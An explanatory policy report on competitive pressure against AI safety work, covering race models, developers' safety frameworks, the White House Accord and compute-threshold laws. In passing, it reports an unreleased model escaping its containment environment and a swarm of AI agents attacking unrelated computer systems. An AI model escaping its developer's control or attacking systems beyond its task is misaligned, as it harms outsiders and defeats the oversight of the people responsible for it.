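# Compute thresholds and safety subsidies: keeping AI developers that comply with safety rules from losing to those that do not

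## Why would a safe AI developer lose to a less careful one?

Competition can put a careful AI developer at a disadvantage. The companies that train the most capable AI models compete for the same customers and investors. If one holds a model back for safety testing, its rivals can sell theirs in the meantime. Compute thresholds and safety subsidies are two policy tools for addressing this problem. A compute threshold puts every developer of a large enough model under the same safety duties. A safety subsidy uses public support to lower the cost of safety work.

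Frontier developers are companies that train models at or near the most capable level. The best known are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), and Google DeepMind (Gemini).

### Training compute and the safety tax

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a model or its developer comes under extra legal duties. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which means adjusting its parameters (the numbers inside it) until its outputs fit the training data. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. Chip makers quote FLOP per second, which measures speed rather than the total amount of work. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of word-pieces in the training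 data. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 10 trillion word-pieces therefore takes about 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

The safety tax is the money, time or performance a developer gives up to make a system safe. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano used the phrase "alignment tax" for what is lost by insisting on AI systems that try to do what people want (Christiano (2020), in *Current work in AI alignment*). In an explainer on the idea, markovial and Dakara expect the tax to fall somewhere between two extremes. With no tax, a safe system performs as well as an unsafe one, so nobody has a reason to build the unsafe kind. With the maximum tax, making a system safe destroys all of its usefulness.

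Safety work costs money for staff, outside testers and computing time. In August 2026 OpenAI estimated that its new safety monitoring required about 20% extra compute, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (2026). This is a large added expense because the company spends more on chips than on anything else.

Delay can hurt more. The same month, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped the closed environment meant to contain it (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). Lost performance is harder to quantify. A filter that blocks questions about dangerous pathogens will probably turn away some honest biologists, who may then switch to another developer.

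### Two developers and two months of testing

Two invented companies, Alder and Birch, finish equally good models on the same day. Customers spend $300 million a month on such models and split it evenly when both are on sale. Six months after the first release, a new generation replaces both. Safety testing takes two months and costs $20 million.

| What the firms do | Alder earns | Birch earns |
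|---|---|---|
| Neither tests | $900 million | $900 million |
| Only Alder tests | $580 million | $1,200 million |
| Only Birch tests | $1,200 million | $580 million |
| Both test | $880 million | $880 million |

If both test, the whole cycle starts two months later and each firm loses only the $20 million. If Alder tests alone, Birch has the market to itself for two months and Alder ends up $320 million worse off than if it had skipped the tests. Alder is also $320 million better off skipping if Birch tests. So each firm skips the tests whatever it expects the other to do, although testing together would have cost them very little.

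In *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, New York Assembly Member Alex Bores, who sponsored the state's AI safety bill, describes how competition could shorten safety testing over several rounds. In his example, one company tests for six months and loses customers to a rival that tests for three. The first company cuts testing to three months for its next model, and then both companies cut it to two months and later to one. Bores adds that AI companies are already shortening their safety evaluations, and Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, names OpenAI as one that has.

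The hypothetical case assumes that customers do not care whether anyone tested the model and that a two-month head start is worth a lot. Formal models of AI races vary such assumptions.

The figures so far leave out accidents. Suppose each untested model has a 1 in 100 chance of causing $50 billion of damage, and testing would find and fix the fault. The expected harm is then $500 million per model. Testing costs society only $20 million, because the other $300 million of Alder's $320 million loss goes to Birch, so testing is clearly worthwhile for society. But most of the damage would fall on people who never bought the model, such as patients of a hospital whose computers go down. If Alder can lose at most $5 billion before going bankrupt, its own expected loss from an accident is $50 million. Alder would therefore want to test if Birch did too, but it would not test alone, because that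 would lose it $320 million.

Lawyers call a firm "judgment-proof" when it could not pay what a court would order. Thomas argues that AI companies will discount catastrophic risks for this reason, and that compensation would come too late for irreversible harms. The argument is strongest for the largest disasters, because a rich developer can pay for an ordinary accident and so has a good reason to prevent one.

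An incident in 2026 showed that AI agents can put outsiders at risk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes the "OpenAI-Hugging Face incident," in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models for others.) Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but Amodei worries that a more capable swarm with the same faults could cause a catastrophe.

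### What developers do when rivals are careless

Frontier developers publish frameworks describing the safeguards they will apply as their models become more dangerous. Some of these frameworks contain clauses about competitors, which is fairly direct evidence that the companies watch each other.

In April 2025 OpenAI wrote into its Preparedness Framework that it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risk landscape had changed, then publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also check that the change did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards on the more protective side. Fortune (2025) reported immediate criticism of the clause. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules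 after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). On 1 September it was still using the framework to classify its Astra model, and its *Path to Astra* linked to the April 2025 update.

Under its original Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability (GovAI, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). It dropped that commitment in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a "collective action problem" as the reason: if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. An Anthropic executive told TIME, in a remark that Semafor repeated, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors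 are blazing ahead."

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. An appendix then makes some promises depend on rivals:

- If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
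- If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such a case, it will match or exceed their safety, and delay until it can.
- If a competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to catch up, but will not necessarily delay.

The appendix therefore does not oblige Anthropic to wait in the situation people worry about most, when the race is close and at least one capable rival is careless. The company clarified in April 2026 that it can still pause whenever it thinks fit, and its summaries of revisions up to May 2026 mention no change to the promises about competitors.

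The change reflects a forecast rather than a loss Anthropic had suffered, since the company wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". Competition was not its only reason. Anthropic (2026) also complained that tests often could not determine whether a model had crossed a danger line, and that the political climate had turned against regulation. Some of the security it had envisaged for later models was probably more than any single company could achieve. It also reported that the safeguards it had already introduced, mainly against chemical and biological weapons, came at a reasonable cost. Thomas writes that the competitive structure left Anthropic "no choice", which is a stronger claim than Anthropic's own.

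OpenAI's pause in August 2026 is a better test because a developer actually bore the tax alone. Constantin reported that Anthropic saw no need to pause. In November, OpenAI said in *People must remain in control of the future* that the pause had hurt it competitively and that a developer which holds back by itself can lose ground. It called for shared safety standards. OpenAI is not a neutral judge of how much its own caution set it back, but the pause shows that a frontier developer will sometimes slow down without its rivals, at least after a scare.

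### The race to the top

Amodei (2026) thinks competition can also improve safety. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* describes a "Race to the Top" in which one company shows that a responsible practice is workable, and market forces then push the others to copy it. For example, when a candidate picks Anthropic because of a safety practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Amodei writes that after a few such messages, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

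OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one, and some companies also built filters like Anthropic's to block bioweapons requests. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks during 2025.

Safety practices spread slowly between developers. Meta published its first framework 17 months after Anthropic did, a very long time in AI. Pressure from recruits and customers may also improve the typical developer without improving the worst one, who matters most in a field where a single accident could be catastrophic. Most of these risk measures remain voluntary, as Bengio and colleagues note, and a company can withdraw a voluntary promise, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause.

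Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic has to be in the lead to do the most to raise other developers' standards, and that staying in the lead makes everyone build faster. Amodei concedes this tension, calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real", and now wants legislation as well. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that the commercial race is dangerous but asks whether the industry should police itself at all, given that Amodei's company is currently winning.

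### Two remedies, and what "fair" means

Christiano distinguishes two broad ways to deal with a safety tax, according to the EA Forum's *Alignment tax* entry. One is to get developers to bear it, for instance by coordinating so that they all do so together, and the other is to reduce it.

A common rule is a requirement that binds every competitor in the market. If the law made both Alder and Birch test for two months, the cost to each would drop from $320 million to $20 million, since neither could sell while the other was testing. Lawmakers do not want to burden a student with a small model, so they need a way to pick out the developers the rule should cover. Training compute is a popular choice because a developer can estimate it before training starts, and because more compute has generally produced more capable models. Some rules add a company-size gate, a second test such as annual revenue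 that a developer must also meet before the rule applies. But if Birch operates somewhere the rule does not apply, it becomes an under-regulated competitor, and Alder again loses $320 million. Business may then move to Birch and others like it, a shift that economists call leakage.

A safety subsidy is public support, such as a grant, a tax credit or free time on a government computer, given in return for safety work or safer products. Used alone, it can be very expensive. Testing costs Alder $320 million and saves it $50 million in expected accident losses, so the government would have to offer more than $270 million to make testing worthwhile for Alder, and the same for Birch. That is over $540 million for tests that cost $40 million to run. Under a common rule, $20 million per firm would cover the full cost. Public money can also reduce the cost of testing. If better methods cut testing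 from two months to one without changing the price of the tests, the cost to a firm that tests alone falls to $170 million. Some of any subsidy may pay for work a developer would have done anyway. The share of subsidised safety work that would not have happened without the money is called additionality.

"Fair" here means equal duties for equal risk, even if compliance takes a larger share of a small firm's revenue. A $20 million testing programme costs 0.2% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion a year, and 20% for one that takes in $100 million. If their models are equally dangerous, both should still run the tests, because an accident would do the same harm whatever the developer's size. Anthropic recommends sparing smaller developers "unnecessary compliance burden", which fits this definition as long as their models are less risky. If they are not, a subsidy can help small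 firms pay for the tests without exempting them.

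## Would a rule that binds every developer stop the race?

A common rule cut Alder's cost of caution from $320 million to $20 million because Birch had to wait too. Economists and game theorists have built more detailed models of the same race, and in most of them a rule that binds everyone makes the outcome safer. The size of the improvement depends largely on whether the rule limits how fast companies go or only sets how much safety work they must do.

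### When careless development spreads

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, model two companies racing to dominate a field with AI. In each round of the race, a company plays either SAFE or UNSAFE. SAFE costs c and moves the company forward at speed 1. UNSAFE costs nothing and moves it forward at a higher speed, s. The two companies also earn b between them in every round from the products they already sell, and they share it in proportion to their speed:

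| One company's earnings per round | Rival plays SAFE | Rival plays UNSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| It plays SAFE | b/2 − c | b/(s + 1) − c |
| It plays UNSAFE | sb/(s + 1) | b/2 |

The company that finishes first wins the main reward, a large prize B, and companies that finish together split it. But a company that never takes precautions has a probability p of a disaster in which it loses everything it has earned.

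Han and colleagues use a prize of 10,000, a race of about 100 rounds, b = 4 and c = 1. If careless work is 1.5 times as fast and carries a 60% risk of disaster, the average earnings per round, prize included, come to:

| One company's average over the race | Rival always SAFE | Rival always UNSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| It always plays SAFE | 51 | 0.6 |
| It always plays UNSAFE | 61 | 31 |

As with Alder and Birch, each company earns more by being careless, whatever its rival does, but both would earn more if both were careful than if both were careless.

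The trap exists only for some levels of risk. Its limits are easy to find because the prize, B, is so large that earnings along the way hardly matter. If two careful companies need W rounds to finish, each averages B/(2W) per round. Two careless companies finish s times as fast but keep their winnings only with probability 1 − p, so each averages (1 − p)sB/(2W). Both companies are better off being careful together when p > 1 − 1/s.

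The upper limit depends on what a company does when it cannot tell how its rival will behave. Suppose it thinks the rival is equally likely to be careful or careless. If it plays SAFE, it gets half the prize against a careful rival and nothing against a careless one. If it plays UNSAFE, it gets the whole prize against a careful rival and half against a careless one. It also arrives sooner, but it may lose everything. UNSAFE does better on average when p < 1 − 1/(3s). Han and colleagues model a population of companies that tend to copy whoever is earning more, and the same comparison determines which strategy tends to spread.

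So carelessness spreads, even though everyone would be better off without it, when the risk p satisfies 1 − 1/s < p < 1 − 1/(3s). If s = 1.5, this range is about 33% to 78%.

Within this range, a rule that made both companies play SAFE would raise the profits of both. When the risk is below 33%, the rule would lower their profits, because they gain more from the extra speed than they lose to disasters. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. Above 78%, the danger is enough to keep most companies careful without a rule. The payoffs also imply that up to about 67%, a company would cheat even if it were certain that its rival was careful, so somebody has to enforce the rule. Between 67% and 78%, a company with that certainty would be careful too, so a credible way for the two to check on each other might be enough.

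The threshold for regulation is very high in this model, at a 33% chance of disaster, because a disaster hurts only the careless company. For Alder and Birch, testing was worthwhile for society at a risk of only 1%, because most of the damage fell on outsiders. Including harm to outsiders in the race model would reduce the lower limit, probably by a lot. The upper limit would not change, because it depends only on what the companies themselves stand to gain and lose. The trap also covers a wider range of risks when carelessness saves less time. If careless work is only 10% faster, the range runs from 9% to 70%.

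Companies in this race cannot discipline each other by starting with SAFE and then repeating the rival's last move. That strategy sustains cooperation in many repeated games, but here the careless rival gets ahead in the first round and still takes the whole prize. OpenAI's clause about adjusting its requirements when a rival releases a risky system resembles this strategy. The clause may protect OpenAI's market share, but it would not deter the rival in a race like this one. Han and colleagues therefore go on to study penalties and rewards.

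### Limiting speed, or only requiring safety work

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much difference a common rule could make. It models three frontier developers during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can do the work of machine-learning engineers and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses a fixed share of its compute for research that makes its models more capable, uses another 5% for safety research, and serves customers with the rest. Safety research builds up knowledge that makes every later model less dangerous, so a developer that goes slowly has more of this knowledge when it reaches each level of capability.

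A catastrophe at any one developer ruins all three, but each developer counts only its own loss when it decides how fast to go. Each also wants a commercial prize, which it is more likely to win if it arrives early. A one-year lead over two rivals that are level with each other raises a developer's chance of winning from 33% to 55%.

Gan then calculates how much a month of delay must reduce the danger before a developer will accept it. Danger is measured as cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly rates of catastrophe over the whole period. If the three developers decided together, a reduction of 0.25 percentage points would make up for getting their rewards a month later. A racing developer demands about 8.3 points, or 33 times as much. Only 0.5 points of the difference are due to it ignoring its rivals' losses, and the other 7.5 are due to the contest for the prize.

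In the main scenario, racing developers put half their compute into capability research, finish in 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. Under a common rule they would take 69 months, and the risk would be about 6%. "Common rule" has a narrow meaning here: it sets the same research share for every developer, and so limits speed. Gan also tries a requirement that every developer do more safety research while remaining free to choose its speed:

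| Share of compute every developer must spend on safety | Risk if developers race | Risk if a common rule also limits speed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 75% | 6% |
| 10% | 67.5% | 5% |
| 25% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

Five times as much safety research lowers the risk by about 21 percentage points, while limiting speed lowers it by 69. One reason research lowers it less is that developers respond to safer technology by going faster, since they have less to gain from waiting when each step forward is less dangerous.

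Gan may exaggerate this response. With 25% of compute on safety, the racing developers put the other 75% into research and leave none for their customers, which they can do only because the model ignores customer revenue. A real company needs that revenue and would probably speed up less. Some safety duties take time as well as compute. A law that made everyone test for two months before release would fall somewhere between the two columns.

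Gan assumed the 18 months and the 75%, taking both from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then adjusted the strength of the contest until racing developers chose to spend half their compute on research. From these assumptions, the model estimates how much slower the same companies would go if they decided together. If the risk of racing is 25% instead of 75%, the common rule still lowers it to 3.8%. Gan cannot reproduce the assumed race at any strength of contest if the risk is below about 12%, and surveys of AI researchers report median estimates of only 5% to 10%. Gan replies that the risk in a full-speed takeoff should be higher than these general estimates.

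The common rule is also close to a ban on capability research, which would get 0.06% of compute. The period ends after 69 months only because Gan assumes that compute keeps doubling every six months, until the developers have almost 3,000 times as much as they started with. The model does not include a source of funding for those chips. A milder rule that can delay the finish by no more than 12 months lengthens the period to 30 months and leaves a 47% risk.

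If only one developer cuts its research to 0.06% of compute, its rivals have one fewer competitor to beat and cut theirs from 50% to 35%. The risk of catastrophe falls by 18 points to 57%, which is 27% of the improvement that the common rule would bring. Milder restraint gives a similar fraction. One developer at 10% brings the risk to 68%, compared with 52% if all three did the same. An 18-point fall is a large reduction for one company to achieve, but the company would give up almost all hope of winning the prize, so it is unlikely to volunteer.

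Perfect openness would work as well as the common rule, because if every developer immediately published every capability finding, nobody could get ahead and racing would be pointless. Gan points out that real developers publish late and keep some research private, and that foreign rivals would read the findings too. The model has no foreign developers, so its common rule applies to every developer by assumption.

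### Could companies slow down without a law?

In Gan's model, developers choose a speed once and keep to it. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two companies change speed at any moment in response to each other, which can make voluntary restraint stable.

In their model, safety research advances at a steady rate, which is slower than the companies' full speed. Nothing goes wrong while the more capable company stays within what safety research can handle, but if it goes further, it risks a disaster that permanently ends both companies' profits. Racing means advancing at full speed, and pacing means advancing only as fast as safety research does. When one company is ahead, pacing requires it to wait while the other catches up.

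Whether companies race or pace depends on how the rate of disaster compares with the profits from speed. Let a company's profit grow at rate α as its own capability increases and shrink at a lower rate β as its rival's does, and let g be the speed of safety research as a fraction of full speed.

- When the disaster rate is below (1 − g)(α − β), two companies that race together gain more from faster growth than they lose from the danger. They race, and no promise to pace would last.
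- When it is above (1 − g)α, the danger outweighs even what a leader gives up by slowing down on its own. Pacing is stable and constant racing is not.
- In between, both are stable. Each company paces if it expects the other to pace, and races if it expects the other to race.

(The "disaster rate" is really an average that gives more weight to the near future, because the danger can grow as the companies pull further ahead of safety research.)

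One of Fudenberg and Koh's examples has α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½, which puts the limits at 0.5 and 1. At a disaster rate of 0.9, two level companies are each worth 0.40 if both pace and 0.345 if both race, so both would prefer to pace. But a leader that paces while its rival races is worth only 0.340. That is about 1.5% less than if it races too, which is enough to keep the race going.

In this middle range, a law would mainly have to give each company confidence that the other will slow down, since both are willing to slow down together. Below the range, both companies prefer to race, so a law would have to restrain them against their will. That may well be necessary, because a risk too small to worry the two companies can still be unacceptable to everybody else.

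Faster safety research and more patient companies make pacing easier to sustain. Delay makes it harder, because once models are far enough ahead of safety research, waiting for the research to catch up takes so long that the leader prefers to keep racing.

The threat that a rival will speed up too deters a company from racing only if the rival can see it racing. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag between when a company builds a model and when it releases it. If the lag is six months and safety research moves at half of full speed, a company that secretly races can build a lead equal to three months of full-speed work before its rival notices. The rival can retaliate, but the cheater keeps its lead. In the middle range, pacing breaks down once the lag is too long, unless the danger is high enough to deter secret racing by itself. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working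 inside the companies, such as staff from the testing organisation METR, could shorten the lag by tracking models before release.

Retaliation works in Fudenberg and Koh's model because profits arrive continuously, so a cheater has future profits to lose. It fails in Han and colleagues' model because nearly everything depends on one prize at the end, and a small head start can decide who wins it before anyone responds. The AI market looks more like the first case today, with steady revenue and a new generation of AI models every few months. It would look more like the second if the first company to automate AI research could use that automation to get far ahead of the rest.

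Competition can make companies release too late as well as too early. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two companies with similar technology that either release it at once or spend a period testing it. Releasing first wins a larger share of the market, which can push both into a premature release. Sometimes each would wait if the other did, and releases early only for fear that the other will. But an early release also reveals to both companies whether the technology is safe. If testing is not very informative, each may wait for the other to take the risk.

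Choi and colleagues measure "too slow" against what would maximise the two companies' combined profits. When a disaster would do great harm to society, waiting is usually better anyway. They conclude that well-designed liability and a smaller first-mover advantage would help. Because governments have few ways to reduce that advantage, direct regulation may still be justified.

### The White House Accord

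On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Gan lists the four layers of control that each company promised:

1. internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological weapons
2. an internal team that makes sure the controls work
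3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator
4. an independent committee of the board that oversees the results

The companies will also meet regularly to agree on safety standards, which could raise questions under competition law. Trump plans a 10-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

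The Accord is voluntary and has no penalties. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." But the text allows for the four layers to be turned into law later, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the White House was considering this.

Gan predicts that the Accord will not slow the race, and that making it law would not change this. The Accord doesn't limit how fast a company develops AI, so each signatory gains as much from speeding up as it did before. This prediction follows almost directly from how Gan set up the model, but it is a fair reading of the Accord's text. Audits could still reduce the danger by making companies do more safety research, with the effects shown in the table above. If audits made safety research more productive instead,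 developers would cancel 26% to 34% of the gain by racing faster.

Outside auditors might also help by giving companies information about each other's unreleased AI systems, an effect that Gan's model leaves out. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies find it easier to hold back when they have this information. But the Accord does not require companies to publish audit results, so the results can reassure rivals or the government only if they are shared in some other way.

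### Can a rule make AI less safe?

The companies in these races all build their own AI. Many other businesses adapt a general-purpose model that someone else made, and lawmakers have to decide whether to regulate the model's developer or the business that adapts it. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that the wrong choice can reduce safety.

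Their model has one developer of a general-purpose AI and one specialist that adapts it, for instance for medical screening. The two agree on how to split the revenue. The developer then makes the model safe up to some level, and the specialist can raise that level further. Safer products bring in more revenue, and each company's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds. In the simplest example, with revenue split equally, the results are:

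| Legal minimum for safety | Safety after the developer's work | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.49, for the specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.50 for the developer, 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In the second row, the law backfires. It requires the specialist to reach 0.49, so the developer can stop working on safety and let the specialist pay for all of it. Final safety ends up slightly lower than it would be with no law. A lower minimum can do more damage, and by the same formulas, a minimum of 0.38 reduces safety by almost a quarter. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak minimum backfires however the two companies split the revenue, as long as each gets a share, but a minimum at or above the unregulated level never backfires.

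With minimums for both companies, safety doubles and each company earns about a third more. A voluntary agreement could not have achieved this, because each would be tempted to do less than it promised, but the law makes their promises believable. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be why AI companies sometimes ask for regulation.

Compute thresholds bind the company that trains the general-purpose model, so they avoid the mistake in the second row, which is to regulate only the uses of AI and leave developers alone. But regulating only the developer can still achieve less than regulating both developers and uses.

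*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies a similar supply chain and finds no backfire. One provider supplies a model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice. Accidents cost the agencies money, and training the model on more safety data makes accidents rarer. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals. Competition therefore leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profits. But fiercer competition can also reduce profits so much that total safety spending falls. The provider may spend too little on safety because it earns in fees only part of what its safety work is worth to the agencies.

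In this model, minimum safety standards are either harmless or helpful. If the law requires less safety from the agencies than they already provide, nothing changes. If it requires more, they spend more, and the provider does not cut back. If the law binds the provider instead, the agencies may reduce their own safety spending, but never by enough to lower the total. A very strict rule can still drive the provider out of the market or lead the agencies to do without AI.

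Tsoy attributes the disagreement to Laufer and colleagues' model, which treats costs and bargaining more simply and has no competing specialists. The order of events also seems to matter a great deal. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the companies fix the revenue split before any safety work begins. Once the law guarantees the final level of safety, the developer earns nothing extra by contributing to safety. Tsoy's provider does its safety work first and negotiates its fee afterwards. A legal minimum makes that work more valuable because the work spares the agencies an expense they could not otherwise avoid, and the provider can charge for this saving. Many businesses rent a finished model, which is closer to Tsoy's sequence, although a small customer has little room to negotiate.

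Tsoy also assumes that the law is perfectly enforced and that AI does not let one agency drive the others out of business. More importantly, the model covers everyday errors but not catastrophic risk. A travel agency has good reason to prevent its chatbot's mistakes because it pays for them, but a frontier developer would pay for only a small part of the damage from a catastrophe. Neither supply-chain model includes a race between frontier developers, because both have just one company making the underlying AI. Such developers may well skip the tests to get ahead of each other, even if travel agencies are competing to have the safest chatbot.

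## Which developers do compute thresholds cover?

In most of the race models, the common rule covers every developer by assumption. Lawmakers have to decide which developers to cover, and since 2023 many have used training compute to decide. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP. California, New York and Illinois set theirs ten times higher, at 10^26, and apply most of the duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

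### Estimating training compute

The rule of thumb for training compute comes from counting the arithmetic for each token, or word-piece, of training text. At each token the model predicts what comes next. Each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, so the prediction takes about 2 operations per parameter. The training program then works out how to adjust every parameter, which takes about twice as much work, or 4 operations per parameter. Together these make 6 operations per parameter for each token:

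training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU threshold and below California's. Meta reported using 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train Llama 3.1 405B, a model of about this size released in 2024. A model with 400 billion parameters would need about 42 trillion training tokens to reach California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

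For "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, the formula should count only the parameters in use. Training a model that has 1 trillion parameters but uses 50 billion per token on 15 trillion tokens takes about 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below both thresholds.

The three state laws also count later training, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and error, guided by rewards. If the developer of the 400-billion-parameter model used another 7 × 10^25 FLOP for reinforcement learning, the total would be 1.06 × 10^26 FLOP, and California's law would apply.

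### Four laws and a rescinded order

The California, New York and Illinois laws share most of their wording. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of California's law, defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. A "large frontier developer" is one that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting the companies that control it or that it controls. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, usually called SB 315, use the same two tests.

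| Rule | Compute threshold | Company-size gate | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | None | Evaluate models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | $500 million revenue for most duties | Publish and follow a safety framework, summarise risk assessments, report incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
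| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Same as California | Framework and summaries as in California, report incidents within 72 hours, register with the state | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Same as California | As in New York, plus whistleblower protection and a yearly outside audit | Same as New York | Takes effect 1 January 2027, framework and audits from 2028 |
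| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | None | Report training plans, security measures and safety-test results to the federal government | None set out in the order | Issued October 2023, rescinded January 2025 |

President Biden's executive order brought the 10^26 figure into American policy. President Trump rescinded the order on his first day back in office, but state lawmakers had already borrowed its threshold, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The federal government has not adopted another binding threshold since. Trump's June 2026 order only set up a voluntary way for companies to give the government early access to their models.

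The EU presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if it passes 10^25 FLOP. Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, but may argue that the model is not capable enough to pose such a risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. CSIS concludes that the EU covers more models, more kinds of risk and a wider set of harms than any American state. The American laws focus on catastrophes, meaning single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes its developer's or user's control.

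The penalties differ even more than the thresholds. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum EU fine is $300 million, close to the $320 million that Alder lost by testing alone. The threat of a fine that size could therefore plausibly change what a developer does, but a $1 million fine would not.

### Each developer keeps its own promises

The state laws don't require Alder and Birch to run the same tests. SB 53 lists ten topics that a framework must address, including how the developer decides that a model is dangerous and how it protects the model from theft. It doesn't set a minimum amount of testing or a maximum level of risk. If Alder promises two months of tests and Birch promises two weeks, both comply by doing what they promised.

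SB 53 also lets a developer weaken its framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. The law was already in force in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Making it an offence to break a current promise is useful, but developers can still promise less when a rival gets ahead.

Publication gives competitors some information about each other, which makes restraint easier to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But the model depends on developers seeing what a rival is doing before release. Under the state laws, large developers send their assessments of risks from unreleased models to the state confidentially, usually every three months, so their rivals do not see them.

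Frontier developers below the revenue gate have much lighter duties. They must publish basic facts about each new model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses. They must also report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the penalty clauses in California and New York mention only large frontier developers, so a smaller developer that hides an incident breaks the law without facing a fine under those clauses.

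### Which companies are these?

Officials have seldom named the companies that a threshold covers. The Illinois Senate Democrats described SB 315 as applying to developers of "advanced models such as ChatGPT and Claude", which are made by OpenAI and Anthropic. New York's law will soon require every large frontier developer to file a disclosure statement before it develops or operates a frontier model in the state, and the office that runs the scheme will have to publish a list of the developers that have filed. The law exempts academic research at accredited New York universities.

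In Europe, the closest thing to a list of covered developers is the Commission's register of companies that signed its Code of Practice, a voluntary way of showing compliance with the AI Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The register does not reliably show which developers are above the 10^25 FLOP threshold, because several small companies also signed, and Meta must obey the Act even though it did not sign the code.

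### The proposals

**The FRONTIER Act.** Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced this federal bill, H.R. 9925, in July 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the 10^26 threshold but replaces the single revenue gate with two tiers, both measured over the previous 36 months:

- A "large" developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It must publish and follow a framework, register with the government and pay for a yearly outside audit.
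- A "very large" developer has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion on AI development. It must also hire a licensed verification organisation to judge whether its safeguards are good enough that the benefits of its models outweigh the catastrophic risk.

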